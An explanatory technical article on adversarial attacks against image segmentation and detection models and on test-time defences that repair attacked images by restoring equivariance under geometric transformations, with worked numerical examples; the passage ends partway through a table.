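# Test-time defences for segmentation and detection models that compare outputs under geometric transformations

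## Dense prediction, adversarial perturbations and defences at inference time

Segmentation and detection models are neural networks that assign a class to each pixel of an image or draw an outline or box around each object. An attacker can make nearly all of that output wrong by altering the pixel values very slightly, often too little for a person to notice. The attacker computes this alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, for one exact arrangement of pixels, and it often loses some of its effect when somebody flips, resizes, shifts or slightly rotates the image. Several defences exploit this weakness. The defender transforms the incoming image, runs the model on it, undoes the transformation on the output, and compares the result with the output for the untransformed image. The defender can use the comparison to repair the image, average several predictions, or trigger an alarm.

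Researchers first studied adversarial perturbations on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) extended the attack to models with many outputs per image in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) found that perturbations made for one image scale work less well at another, and that the same holds for other transformations. However, they noted that transforming the input gave only a marginal benefit once the attacker took the transformation into account, a limitation that has applied to these defences ever since.

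### Three tasks and their scores

Dense prediction covers tasks whose output corresponds to positions in the image. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class to every pixel. Two standard test sets are Cityscapes, which has street scenes photographed from cars and 19 classes, and PASCAL VOC, which has internet photographs and 21 classes. Semantic segmentation does not separate objects of the same class, so two parked cars that touch form a single "car" region. Instance segmentation separates them by giving each object its own mask (the set of pixels that belong to it), along with a class and a confidence.

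Box detection outputs a rectangle for each object instead of a mask. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the output for each object as five numbers: two coordinates for a corner, a height, a width and a class. Many detectors first generate a large number of candidate boxes, called proposals, then classify each one and discard near-duplicates. Depth estimation is also a dense task, but it predicts a distance at each pixel instead of a class.

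The usual score for semantic segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, take the pixels that the model gave that class and the pixels that truly have it. The IoU is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union, or

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels correctly given the class, FP those wrongly given it, and FN those that should have had it and did not. The mIoU is the average over classes, here on a scale where 100 is perfect.

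Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of road and two of car, and the model mislabels one car pixel as road. Road has TP = 8, FP = 1 and FN = 0, so its IoU is 8/9, or 88.9%. Car has TP = 1, FP = 0 and FN = 1, so its IoU is 50%. The mIoU is therefore 69.4%, although pixel accuracy is 90%. If the model had labelled every pixel as road, pixel accuracy would still be 80%, but mIoU would fall to 40%. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) prefer mIoU in *Houdini* because pixel accuracy overstates performance when a few classes cover most of the image.

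Models that detect individual objects need a different score, because they can miss an object or report one that isn't there. Average precision (AP) starts from the model's predictions, sorted from most to least confident. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true object, not already matched, exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Going down the list, the evaluator records precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) as more of the true objects are found, then averages it. With two true cars and three predictions that are in turn correct, wrong and correct, precision is 1 when the first car is found and 2/3 when the second is, so AP is about 83 out of 100. The final score is averaged over classes and usually over several IoU thresholds. IoU is computed between rectangles for box detection and between masks for instance segmentation, where the score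 is called mask AP. Mask AP tends to be low even without an attack. In *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a Mask R-CNN model scored 34.5 on clean images from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs.

### Attacks within a bound

An attack needs a limit, or the attacker could simply paste in another picture. The usual limit is the perturbation bound ε, the most by which the attacker may change any pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 4/255 allows a change of four levels either way. Within that limit the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage:

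maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel value,

where x is the image, f the model, y the correct labels and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Arnab and colleagues tried bounds from 0.25 to 32 levels. The smallest already caused errors in every segmentation model they tested, and the largest was conspicuous to the eye.

The damage from an adversarial perturbation depends far more on its pattern than on its size. Xie and colleagues cut the mIoU of one segmentation network from 65.49 to 4.09 with changes of fewer than ten intensity levels. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbation before adding it, the mIoU was 65.47.

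Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find such a pattern. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would make the loss rise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for classifiers. The steps are these:

1. Add random noise within ±ε to the clean image.
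2. Run the model, compute the loss and work out its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the clean image, or outside the valid colour range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is up.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

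xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

With ε = 4 and α = 1, the attacker may change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124. If the random start is 122 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 123, then to 124, and stays there because the projection brings each further step back to 124. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a particular wrong output, y becomes that output and the step changes sign.

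The fast gradient sign method, a predecessor of PGD, takes a single step of size ε. Its iterative version divides ε by the number of steps, so the perturbation cannot leave the allowed range. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD needs clipping because it starts from random noise and its step size can be chosen freely.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their experiments used classifiers on two datasets of small images, and their argument is about how high the loss goes. For a dense output, a high loss does not always correspond to a badly wrong output.

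### Why thousands of labels differ from one

When a model predicts a single label, raising the loss and making the label wrong are nearly equivalent. A segmentation attacker has to flip thousands of labels with one shared perturbation, and plain PGD maximises the average of their losses. The usual per-pixel loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This loss has no upper bound, so PGD can keep raising the average through pixels that are already wrong. In a two-class problem, lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a misclassified pixel adds about 4.6 to the total loss and changes no label, while lowering p from 0.9 to 0.4 at a correctly classified pixel flips its label but adds only about 0.8.

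The gradient has the same bias. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked correctly classified and misclassified pixels during attacks and found that the misclassified ones made up most of the loss. PGD eventually reaches the remaining pixels, but it needs many iterations. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) say this slowness led to the early, mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently harder to fool than classifiers. A defence tested with too few PGD steps can therefore look much better than it is.

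In box detection, an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, and perturbing the image may lead the detector to propose new ones that the attacker did not target. Xie and colleagues addressed this by relaxing the filter that removes near-duplicate proposals, which raised the number of proposals per image from around 300 to around 3,000. Nearly every plausible box then lay within a few pixels of one they had attacked.

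The experiments on test-time defences draw on a handful of attacks besides PGD. Each changes one ingredient:

- Momentum PGD (MIM), from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, steps along a running sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction and helps the search out of poor local maxima; it treats dense outputs no differently from single labels.
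- Houdini, from Cisse and colleagues, replaces the training loss with a differentiable stand-in for the task's own score, such as mIoU.
- Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), from Xie and colleagues, assigns a wrong label to every pixel or proposal and sums gradients only over those that are still correct.
- SegPGD, from Gu and colleagues, puts all the weight on correctly classified pixels at the start and moves towards equal weights by the end.
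- CosPGD, from Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, scales each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the prediction and the label, a smooth weight that also works for tasks with numerical outputs, such as estimating motion.

Gu and colleagues report that if the attacker ignores pixels that are already wrong, some of them become correct again after a few more steps. SegPGD's shifting weights address this problem. The finding also implies that a perturbation's effect on any one pixel is fairly fragile, even on the image being attacked.

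Some of these refinements matter more than others. On a Cityscapes model that Mao and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, PGD reduced mIoU to 26.61, momentum to 26.59 and Houdini to 23.47. Momentum seems more useful in attacks that transfer to a model the attacker cannot inspect. In one of Dong and colleagues' classifier experiments, it raised the success rate on such a model from 22.8% to 48.8%, while the attacks with and without momentum both fooled the inspected model every time.

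### Defending in training or in use

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner problem is the attack, and PGD gives an approximate solution to it. The outer problem is ordinary training on the images that come out.

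Adversarial training makes segmentation models more robust but lowers their accuracy on clean images. Mao and colleagues tested one architecture on Cityscapes. The ordinary model scored 58.29 mIoU on clean images and 1.31 under PGD with ε = 4/255. The adversarially trained model scored 53.23 on clean images, about five points lower, but kept about half of that score under attack, at 26.61. Adversarial training is also slow because every training image needs its own attack. Gu and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 30 times the normal training time for classifiers. One-step attacks can reduce that time for classifiers, but they are too weak against segmentation models to be of much use in training them.

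A test-time defence acts while the model is in use. It needs no retraining, and a developer can add it on top of adversarial training. Mao and colleagues argue that training prepares a model only for the corruptions that somebody anticipated, whereas a defence that runs on each image can respond to whatever is in that image. However, this adds computation for every image, attacked or not, instead of in a one-off training run. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, timed nine such defences for classifiers and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long as the undefended model. According to Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, no single mechanism deals with all attacks, and earlier surveys covered object detection far less than classification.

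Test-time defences fall into four groups, according to what the defender does with the image or the model.

Some defences repair the input by changing the image before the final prediction, which Croce and colleagues call input purification. In one version, the defender picks a quantity that is normally high for clean images and low for attacked ones, then searches for a small change to the image that raises it. The search is much like PGD, but it is used for defence and has its own limit on how much any pixel value can change. Other versions pass the image through a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like.

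To adapt the model, the defender adjusts some of the network's parameters, its internal statistics or its intermediate activations for the current input, and leaves the image unchanged.

In test-time augmentation, the defender runs several transformed copies of the image through the model and averages the outputs, with no search involved. Dense tasks also require alignment. The output for a flipped image is itself flipped, a property called equivariance, so the defender has to flip it back before averaging. If the model were invariant to flips instead, the output would stay the same.

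The same transformed copies can be used to detect an attack. *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023) lists detecting adversarial images among the established uses of test-time augmentation. Detection does not recover the correct output, so the system must still handle the image, for example by rejecting it or running a slower repair on it.

### What the attacker knows

The measured strength of any of these defences depends on what the evaluator lets the attacker know.

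White-box access means the attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs, and often has to build the attack on a substitute model.

A defence-aware attack, also called an adaptive attack, is designed with full knowledge of both the model and the defence. An attacker with white-box access to the model may still compute the perturbation as though there were no defence, in which case the attack is not adaptive.

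Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a technique for attacking defences whose gradients are missing or useless. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a simple function, often the identity, when computing gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that the identity can be a poor substitute for a defence that runs many repair steps, so a defence that withstands BPDA may still fail against an attack that uses a better approximation.

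Expectation over transformation (EoT) is a way to attack a defence that behaves randomly, such as one that adds noise or picks a random rotation. The attacker averages predictions and gradients over many runs on the same image to find a perturbation that works for most of the random choices. The computation required grows with the number of runs.

Transformations can also appear on the attacker's side, and in some research they are the whole problem. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) deals with images that arrive already rotated or otherwise transformed, and looks for a standard pose in which the model will work. In the setting considered here, the attacker instead changes pixel values within ε and leaves the geometry of the scene alone. The defender flips, resizes, shifts and rotates the image, and knows exactly which transformation to undo.

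## Equivariance and invariance as constraints on a model's output

To compare outputs under a transformation, the defender has to know how the two outputs should be related. Let x be the image, g the transformation and F the model. F can also stand for just the model's earlier layers, whose output is a feature map, a grid of vectors that each describe one region of the image. The model is equivariant to g if

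F(x) = g⁻¹(F(g(x))),

and invariant to g if

F(x) = F(g(x)).

Here the inverse transformation g⁻¹ undoes g on the output. The invariance check omits g⁻¹ and compares the two outputs directly. Many papers, including *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (Kim, Kaba and colleagues, 2026), write equivariance as F(g(x)) = g(F(x)). This is equivalent to the form with g⁻¹ when g has an exact inverse.

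The symbol g stands for two operations, one that moves colours in an image and one that moves labels or recalculates coordinates in an output. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) uses the term "same-equivariance" when the two operations are identical. General equivariance only requires the output to change predictably, so a model whose output shifts sideways when the image rotates is also equivariant. Segmentation needs same-equivariance, because a mirrored image of a street should produce a mirrored label map.

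Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant depends on the task. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier that tells dogs from cats should give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, while an object detector's boxes should turn with the image. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) likewise requires a segmentation mask to rotate by the same angle as its image. In *PiCIE* (2021), a method for learning segmentation without labels, zooming in on a house should produce a zoomed-in version of the original segmentation. Mao and colleagues object to invariance here because it removes all information about the transformation, which does harm if the task depends on that information. Dense prediction is such a task because it depends on position, which flips, shifts, rotations and resizing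 all change.

### A grid of twelve pixels

Take a tiny image with sky (S) at the top, road (R) below it and a car (C) two pixels wide on the left. These are the correct label maps for the image and its mirror image:

```
Original      Mirrored
S S S S       S S S S
C C R R       R R C C
R R R R       R R R R
```

Suppose both maps are correct. If the defender flips the right-hand map back, it matches the left-hand map at all twelve positions, so equivariance holds. If the defender compares the maps without flipping, they differ at all four positions in the middle row, so invariance fails even though the model made no mistake. A defence that forced the two maps to match position by position would push a correct output towards a wrong one.

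No correct output for this image can satisfy both equivariance and invariance. If F(g(x)) equals both g(F(x)) and F(x), then g(F(x)) = F(x), so the label map must be its own mirror image. Shifts are more restrictive, because a label map that is unchanged by every shift must have the same label everywhere.

The defender can use invariance by first averaging the whole grid into one vector (average pooling). If each label is written as three numbers, with 1 for its own class and 0 for the other two, averaging over the twelve positions gives (4/12, 6/12, 2/12) for sky, road and car in both maps, so the constraint holds. Mao and colleagues average features in the same way in their baseline invariance defence, because positions no longer match after a spatial transformation.

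However, pooling discards position. There are 13,860 ways to arrange four sky labels, six road labels and two car labels on this grid, and all of them have the same average. Equivariance to flips guarantees that the pooled vector is invariant, because mirroring a grid only reorders its entries, but an invariant pooled vector doesn't guarantee equivariance.

According to Kvinge and colleagues, a common way to build an invariant network is to stack equivariant layers and then pool. *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022) takes this approach for classification, summing over all the transformations at the end. Its segmentation network instead keeps an output that moves with the input.

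### Undoing each transformation

The defender must derive g⁻¹ separately for each transformation and type of output. Mao and colleagues use four resizings, by factors from 0.3 to 2, two rotations of at most 15 degrees, one horizontal flip and one colour change. An object's mask is a grid of yes-or-no labels, so it follows the same rules as a label map, but a box is a set of coordinates and needs its own calculation.

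A horizontal flip is the simplest case, because it is its own inverse and moves every pixel exactly onto another. In an image W pixels wide, with columns numbered from 0, the label in column j moves to column W − 1 − j. A box with left, top, right and bottom edges (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) becomes

(W − x₂, y₁, W − x₁, y₂).

When an image of width W is flipped horizontally, a box's left and right edges swap roles, so (x1, y1, x2, y2) becomes (W − x2, y1, W − x1, y2). With W = 640, a box at (100, 50, 180, 120) moves to (460, 50, 540, 120), and applying the formula again moves it back. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._geometry* uses W in the formula for box edges but W − 1 in the one for single points. A defender who confused the two would misplace everything by a pixel and find disagreement along object borders even in clean images.

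Shifts are also easy to undo for boxes and label maps, since the defender only has to subtract the distance moved. They are harder to undo for feature maps, which are coarser than the image. Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scale Equivariant U-Net* that shifting the input of a convolutional network shifts its feature maps, but that the U-Net, a popular segmentation network, is equivariant only to some shifts. If a network halves the resolution four times, each cell of its coarsest map covers 16 by 16 pixels, and only shifts by multiples of 16 pixels move that map by whole cells.

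#### Resizing and interpolation

Dividing a box's coordinates by the ratios of new to old width and height undoes a resize. The arithmetic is exact, but a one-pixel error in a half-size image becomes a two-pixel error at full size.

Resizing a grid requires values at positions between the existing ones. Features and class probabilities are quantities, so the defender can blend neighbouring values. Class labels are arbitrary numbers. If road is 0, pavement is 1 and building is 2, then averaging road and building would give pavement. PyTorch avoids this by always copying the nearest label when it resizes a mask, even if the user asks for blending.

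Shrinking also destroys detail. Suppose the correct labels for a row of four pixels are road, car, road, road. Keeping every other label leaves road, road, and enlarging that gives four road labels. The car disappears even though the model made no mistake. Sangalli and colleagues therefore treat shrinking as a transformation with no inverse, although shrinking can itself undo an enlargement. They measure consistency on the smaller grid, as the probability that a pixel gets the same label whether the resizing comes before or after segmentation. This uses the form F(g(x)) = g(F(x)), which needs no inverse. A defence that returns every output to full size must allow for some disagreement around thin objects and edges.

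#### Rotation and the problem with boxes

Rotating a label map or mask by the same angle in the opposite direction undoes a rotation. This again requires interpolation for most angles, but not for quarter turns of a square image, where PyTorch can reorder the pixels. In experiments with 45-degree rotations, Kvinge and colleagues found that equivariance weakened from layer to layer, even in networks designed to have it, and suspected that interpolation errors were building up.

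Boxes are harder because most detectors draw them upright, with sides parallel to the edges of the image. Turning such a box back gives a tilted rectangle, which is not a valid output. PyTorch rotates the four corners and draws a new upright box around them. For a box of width w and height h and a rotation by θ, the new box has

width w cos θ + h sin θ and height w sin θ + h cos θ.

If a rectangular sign exactly fills a 100 by 40 box and the image is rotated by 15 degrees, a perfect detector draws an upright box of about 107 by 65 around the sign. Rotating that box back and drawing a new upright box around it gives a box of about 120 by 90. Its IoU with the original box is 4,000/10,800, or 37%, so the two boxes would fail the usual 50% threshold for a match even though the detector was right both times.

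A better formula cannot remove the problem entirely, because a box doesn't determine the shape inside it. *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (Kalra, Stoppi et al., 2021) gives the example of a circle and a square that have the same upright box. After a 45-degree rotation, the circle's box is the same size, but the square's is 41% wider and taller.

Kalra and colleagues studied this ambiguity in training labels, but a defender who rotates predicted boxes has the same problem. They found that, on average, the best guess is to treat the object as the largest ellipse that fits in the box. On COCO images rotated by 10 degrees, detectors trained with ellipse-based labels had an AP of 36.8, compared with 28.4 for detectors trained with the enclosing boxes.

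If the model also outputs a mask, the defender can rotate the mask and draw a new box around it. Alternatively, the defender can use a detector that outputs oriented boxes, which PyTorch's *Transforms on Rotated Bounding Boxes* describes by a centre, width, height and angle. Rotation changes the centre and the angle but not the width or height.

#### Parts that leave the frame

Shifts and rotations can push part of the scene out of the frame. If a 640-pixel-wide image moves 64 pixels to the right, the last 64 columns disappear and an empty strip opens on the left. Shifting the output back leaves only 576 columns to compare. Rotating a square image by 15 degrees about its centre pushes about a tenth of it out of the frame. Mao and colleagues compare outputs only over the region that both views contain.

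Boxes need the same care. If the image shifts 64 pixels to the right, a box that ran from x = 500 to x = 620 would run from 564 to 684, but the frame ends at 640. PyTorch clamps upright boxes to the image, and its documentation warns that this can lose information. Shifted back, the clamped box runs from 500 to 576, so it has lost 44 of its 120 pixels of width. A careful defender would exclude such boxes or compare only their visible parts.

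#### Colour changes

A colour change does not move anything in the image, so the inverse g⁻¹ leaves the label map, mask or box unchanged. The equivariance condition then reduces to F(x) = F(g(x)), which is the invariance condition. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, describe invariance in general as the special case of equivariance in which the transformation has no effect. Under a colour change, a defender can therefore compare outputs position by position without alignment or pooling.

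### How many comparisons each constraint gives

For one transformation of a 100 by 100 feature map, Mao and colleagues count 10,000 comparisons under equivariance, one for each position, and only one under invariance, after pooling. Eight transformations would give up to 80,000 comparisons under equivariance, with some lost at the edges of the frame, and eight under invariance. Invariance gives fewer comparisons because of the pooling, which a colour change does not require, so for a colour change it could also give 10,000.

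Pooling can hide errors by cancelling or diluting them. Suppose a perturbation changes one car label to road and one road label to car in the original view, but doesn't affect the flipped copy. The errors cancel in the average, so the pooled vectors match even though the aligned maps differ at both positions. Errors that don't cancel are diluted, since a change at one of 10,000 positions moves the average by only a ten-thousandth of that change.

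The 10,000 comparisons are not independent, because neighbouring positions in a feature map depend on overlapping parts of the image. A defender can still use them to see where the views disagree, and a repair defence can add them up into the equivariance score, which it then tries to raise.

A defender who compares aligned internal feature maps also has to assume that a flip moves each feature vector to the mirrored position without changing its numbers. But a network might use one number for edges facing left and another for edges facing right, in which case a flip should swap them. Kvinge and colleagues' main measure for feature maps does not account for such swaps. By that measure, ordinary networks trained on rotated digits did not become more equivariant in their intermediate layers during training, and their invariance seemed to arise in the final layers. Final label maps avoid the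 problem of swapped numbers because "car" means the same thing before and after a flip.

### Consistency is not correctness

Both constraints concern only how a model's outputs relate to one another, not whether they match the true labels. A model that labels every pixel of every image as road satisfies both, as does a model that locates every car correctly but always labels it as a bus. A perturbation can therefore evade a defence based on these constraints if it keeps its effect under all the chosen transformations. If the model labels a car as road in the original image and in every transformed copy, the aligned outputs agree and the defence does not detect the attack.

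Kvinge and colleagues observed something close to the constant-output case. They compared networks with random weights to networks trained on handwritten digits, measuring how much the class probabilities changed when the images were rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The untrained networks were far more invariant, probably because they barely responded to the input. The trained networks were more invariant when the researchers looked at internal features and divided the change under rotation by the typical distance between different images. Dividing by this distance exposes a model whose outputs are all nearly alike, but it requires other images for comparison.

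A defender can even make equivariance hold by construction without making the output correct. For a horizontal flip, define a new output

H(x) = ½ [ F(x) + g⁻¹(F(g(x))) ].

Replacing x with its mirror image swaps the two terms and mirrors the result, so H is exactly equivariant to flips for any F. But if F labels the car as road in both views, so does H. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* generalises H by averaging g⁻¹(F(g(x))) over a distribution of transformations g. Kim and colleagues note that averaging over a complete group of transformations guarantees equivariance, but that ordinary test-time augmentation does not.

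Mao and colleagues' estimate of prediction error contains a term for consistent mistakes. At each pixel, let σ be the spread of the aligned predictions across transformations, and let B be the typical size of the bias, the gap between their average and the true value. The estimated average error for an image is

√(2/π) × the average of √(σ² + B²).

If all the views agree, σ is zero, but the estimate is still about 0.8B. More transformed copies can improve the measurement of σ but not of B, which depends on true labels that the defender doesn't have. The analysis also assumes that B is constant and the bias is random noise, but an attack aimed at one particular wrong output need not satisfy that assumption.

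A model's outputs can disagree even when its output on the original image is correct, because it may be wrong only about the transformed copy. Sangalli and colleagues show a U-Net that segments an object correctly at the scale it was trained on but fails on the same object at another scale, with no attacker involved.

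## Repairing an attacked image by restoring equivariance

When the aligned outputs for transformed copies disagree with the output for the original image, the defender can search for a small change to the image, called the repair vector, that reduces the disagreement.

### Reversing attacks on classifiers

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) developed this kind of repair for image classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. An attacker adds a perturbation that raises the classification loss, so a defender would like to add one that lowers it. But computing that loss requires the correct label, which the defender doesn't have when the model is in use. The researchers therefore looked for a second loss that needs no label and that an attack on the classifier also raises.

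They chose the contrastive loss, which comes from self-supervised learning (training on images without labels). The defender makes several random views of the incoming image by cropping it and changing its colours, and does the same with some unrelated images. A network turns each view into a vector z. The loss is low if views of the same image have similar vectors and views of different images don't. For two views i and j of the same image it is

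−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where k runs over the views that i is compared with, and τ is a constant, here 0.2. The function cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose the contrastive loss compares a view of an image with one other view of the same image, at a similarity of 0.9, and one view of an unrelated image, at 0.1. The loss is then about 0.02. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.3, the loss rises to about 0.31. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues found a shift in this direction when they attacked classifiers, even though the attacks did not target the contrastive loss.

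Their defence adds a little random noise to the image, takes 40 gradient steps that lower the contrastive loss, and classifies the result. After each step, it pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than the repair bound, ε_v = 2ε, from the received image. The classifier is unchanged, but the developer must first train a small two-layer network on clean images to produce the vectors z from the classifier's features. The defender also needs a stock of other images for comparison.

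For a classifier with no adversarial training, the repair raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 34.4%. The gains were smaller for models that already resisted attacks. On ImageNet, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 28.52% to 31.32%. Croce and colleagues later attacked the defence more carefully on a smaller dataset and found no gain. The repair also doesn't recover the original image. When it corrected an image's class, it brought the classifier's features only about 10% closer, on average, to those of the clean image.

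#### Why the contrastive loss suits single objects

Two random crops of a photograph of a dog will usually both show part of the dog, so it makes sense for a contrastive loss to pull their vectors together. In a street scene, one crop may show rooftops and sky and the other a parked car. Lowering the loss then makes the features of sky and car more alike, but a segmentation model needs them to be distinct. The loss also pushes apart the vectors of different photographs, which is a problem when both are street scenes containing road, sky and cars.

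Mao and colleagues say that contrastive learning requires object-centred images, which segmentation and detection datasets may not provide. Contrastive repair still recovers some accuracy on these datasets, but generally much less than equivariance-based repair.

As an intermediate step, Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022), in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, repaired images with several self-supervised tasks at once. They were concerned about over-fitting, since a search that improves a single objective can produce an image that does well on that objective without recovering much else. Equivariance also provides many constraints, but doesn't require a separate network for each.

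### The equivariance score

Mao and colleagues replace the contrastive loss with the equivariance score. For transformations g₁ to gₖ, it is

S(x) = Σᵢ cos( gᵢ⁻¹(F(gᵢ(x))), F(x) ).

Here F is the part of the model that produces the feature map. A high sum means the features are close to equivariant. The score requires no labels, other images or additional training, because everything in it comes from the defender's existing model.

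The repair vector r is the bounded change that makes the score as high as possible:

maximise S(xₐ + r) subject to |r| ≤ ε_v at every pixel value,

where xₐ is the image as received, which may or may not contain an attack.

Raising this score may not correct the output, because the similarity is symmetric. The score rises whether the original image's features move towards those of the transformed copies or the copies' features move towards those of the original. The defence depends on the first movement being easier.

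A simplified case shows when that is likely. Suppose the feature vector at one position in the feature map is either (1, 0), which gives the label "road", or (0, 1), which gives "car". The correct label is car, but an attack has changed the original's vector to road. If six of the eight transformed copies have escaped the attack, only two match the original, so the score at this position is 2. Changing the original's vector to car raises the score to 6. But if only two copies have escaped, the score is already 6 with the wrong label, and correcting the original would lower it to 2. The search would instead raise the score by making the last two copies wrong as well.

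In practice, features vary continuously and all nine versions share the same pixel values, so the defender can't change one version's features alone. The example still shows that the defence works only if the perturbation loses enough of its effect under enough of the transformations.

### The repair algorithm

The search takes T steps, numbered by t, and each has two lines:

x′ ← x′ + η · sign( Normalize(∇S(x′)) + N(0, (T − 1 − t)/T) )

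x′ ← Π(x′)

Here x′ is the image under repair, η is the step size and N is Gaussian noise. Π is the projection, as in PGD. In order, the defender does the following:

1. Set x′ to the received image, without a random start.
2. Make the eight transformed copies of x′, run the model on all nine images, align the features and compute the score.
3. Work out the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel value of x′, rescale it and add fresh noise.
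4. Move each pixel value by η, up if the noisy gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Pull back any value that is more than ε_v from the received image.
6. Return to step 2 until T steps are complete, then run the model on x′ in the ordinary way and use that output.

The gradient in step 3 has to pass back through the alignment, the model and the transformation. For a flipped copy, for example, a feature on the left of the aligned map depends on pixels on the right of the copy, which come from the left of x′. The gradient at each pixel is the sum of the contributions from all nine images.

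Rescaling makes the gradient comparable in size to the noise. Without it, the noise would overwhelm gradients of, for example, 0.00001, and the search would be random. The sign function then discards the size of the result, so the noise matters only when it reverses a pixel's direction. At the start, when the noise level is close to 1, a pixel with a rescaled gradient of 0.5 moves the wrong way about 30% of the time, compared with about 2% for a pixel with a gradient of 2. These reversals become rarer as the noise shrinks. The formula reaches zero at the last step if t runs from 0 to T − 1. The published algorithm counts from 1 to T, which is probably a mistake because it would make the final noise level negative.

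This use of noise comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that explores many good solutions instead of finding only the nearest one. Exploring fully would require collecting many repaired images, so Mao and colleagues gradually reduce the noise to zero and keep one image.

The projection is centred on the received image because the defender doesn't have the clean one. If the attacker has moved a pixel by 4 levels and the defender may move it by 6, the repaired pixel can end up 10 levels from its clean value. But a defender with ε_v below ε could not fully undo a perturbation of size ε.

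Equivariance enters the procedure only through the score; Mao and colleagues' invariance baseline uses the same optimiser and changes only the objective. In image classification, *TARO* (2026) also repairs images by searching at test time, but it guides the search with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Light denoising preserves local detail but can leave the perturbation in place. Heavier denoising removes more of it but can change what the image shows. *TARO* combines several noise levels into one target for the repaired image.

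### Settings

Mao and colleagues use the same eight transformations for every task (four resizings, two small rotations, a flip and a colour change). They chose eight because that many fit in the memory of one 2080Ti graphics card when it processes one image at a time. They also set T to 20 for every task, so each image requires 180 runs of the feature extractor, plus the gradient computations and the final prediction. On COCO, repairing one image took about 1.65 seconds, compared with 0.016 seconds for an ordinary prediction. A later defence, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), avoids the search by averaging the aligned features of slightly shifted copies.

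The attacker's bound ε is 4/255, and the repair bound depends on the dataset and the model:

| Dataset and model | Repair bound ε_v | In colour levels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary training | 1.25ε | 5 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary training | 1.5ε | 6 |
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary training | 1.5ε | 6 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 2ε | 8 |
| Cityscapes, adversarial training | 2.5ε | 10 |

The defender is therefore always allowed to change the image more than the attacker is. The bounds also assume that ε is known, but in practice a defender would have to guess it.

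The number of steps used in the COCO experiment is unclear. The experiment's description gives 2 for a symbol that stands for the number of steps in the Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC experiments. This conflicts with the 20 steps stated for all tasks and may be a misprint.

### One pixel under repair

For the models with ordinary training, the stated step size η is 2ε_v, which is unusually large. A single step takes the defender across the whole allowed range, whereas the attacker in the PGD example with ε = 4 moved one level at a time and could stop anywhere in its range.

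Take a pixel value of 120 in the clean image. The attacker, with ε = 4/255, raises it to 124. The defender, with ε_v = 6/255, may choose any value from 118 to 130, and the step is 12 levels. Suppose the noisy gradient is negative, then positive, then positive again, then negative:

| Update | Direction | Before projection | After projection | Change from 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | 112 | 118 | −6 |
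| 2 | up | 130 | 130 | +6 |
| 3 | up | 142 | 130 | +6 |
| 4 | down | 118 | 118 | −6 |

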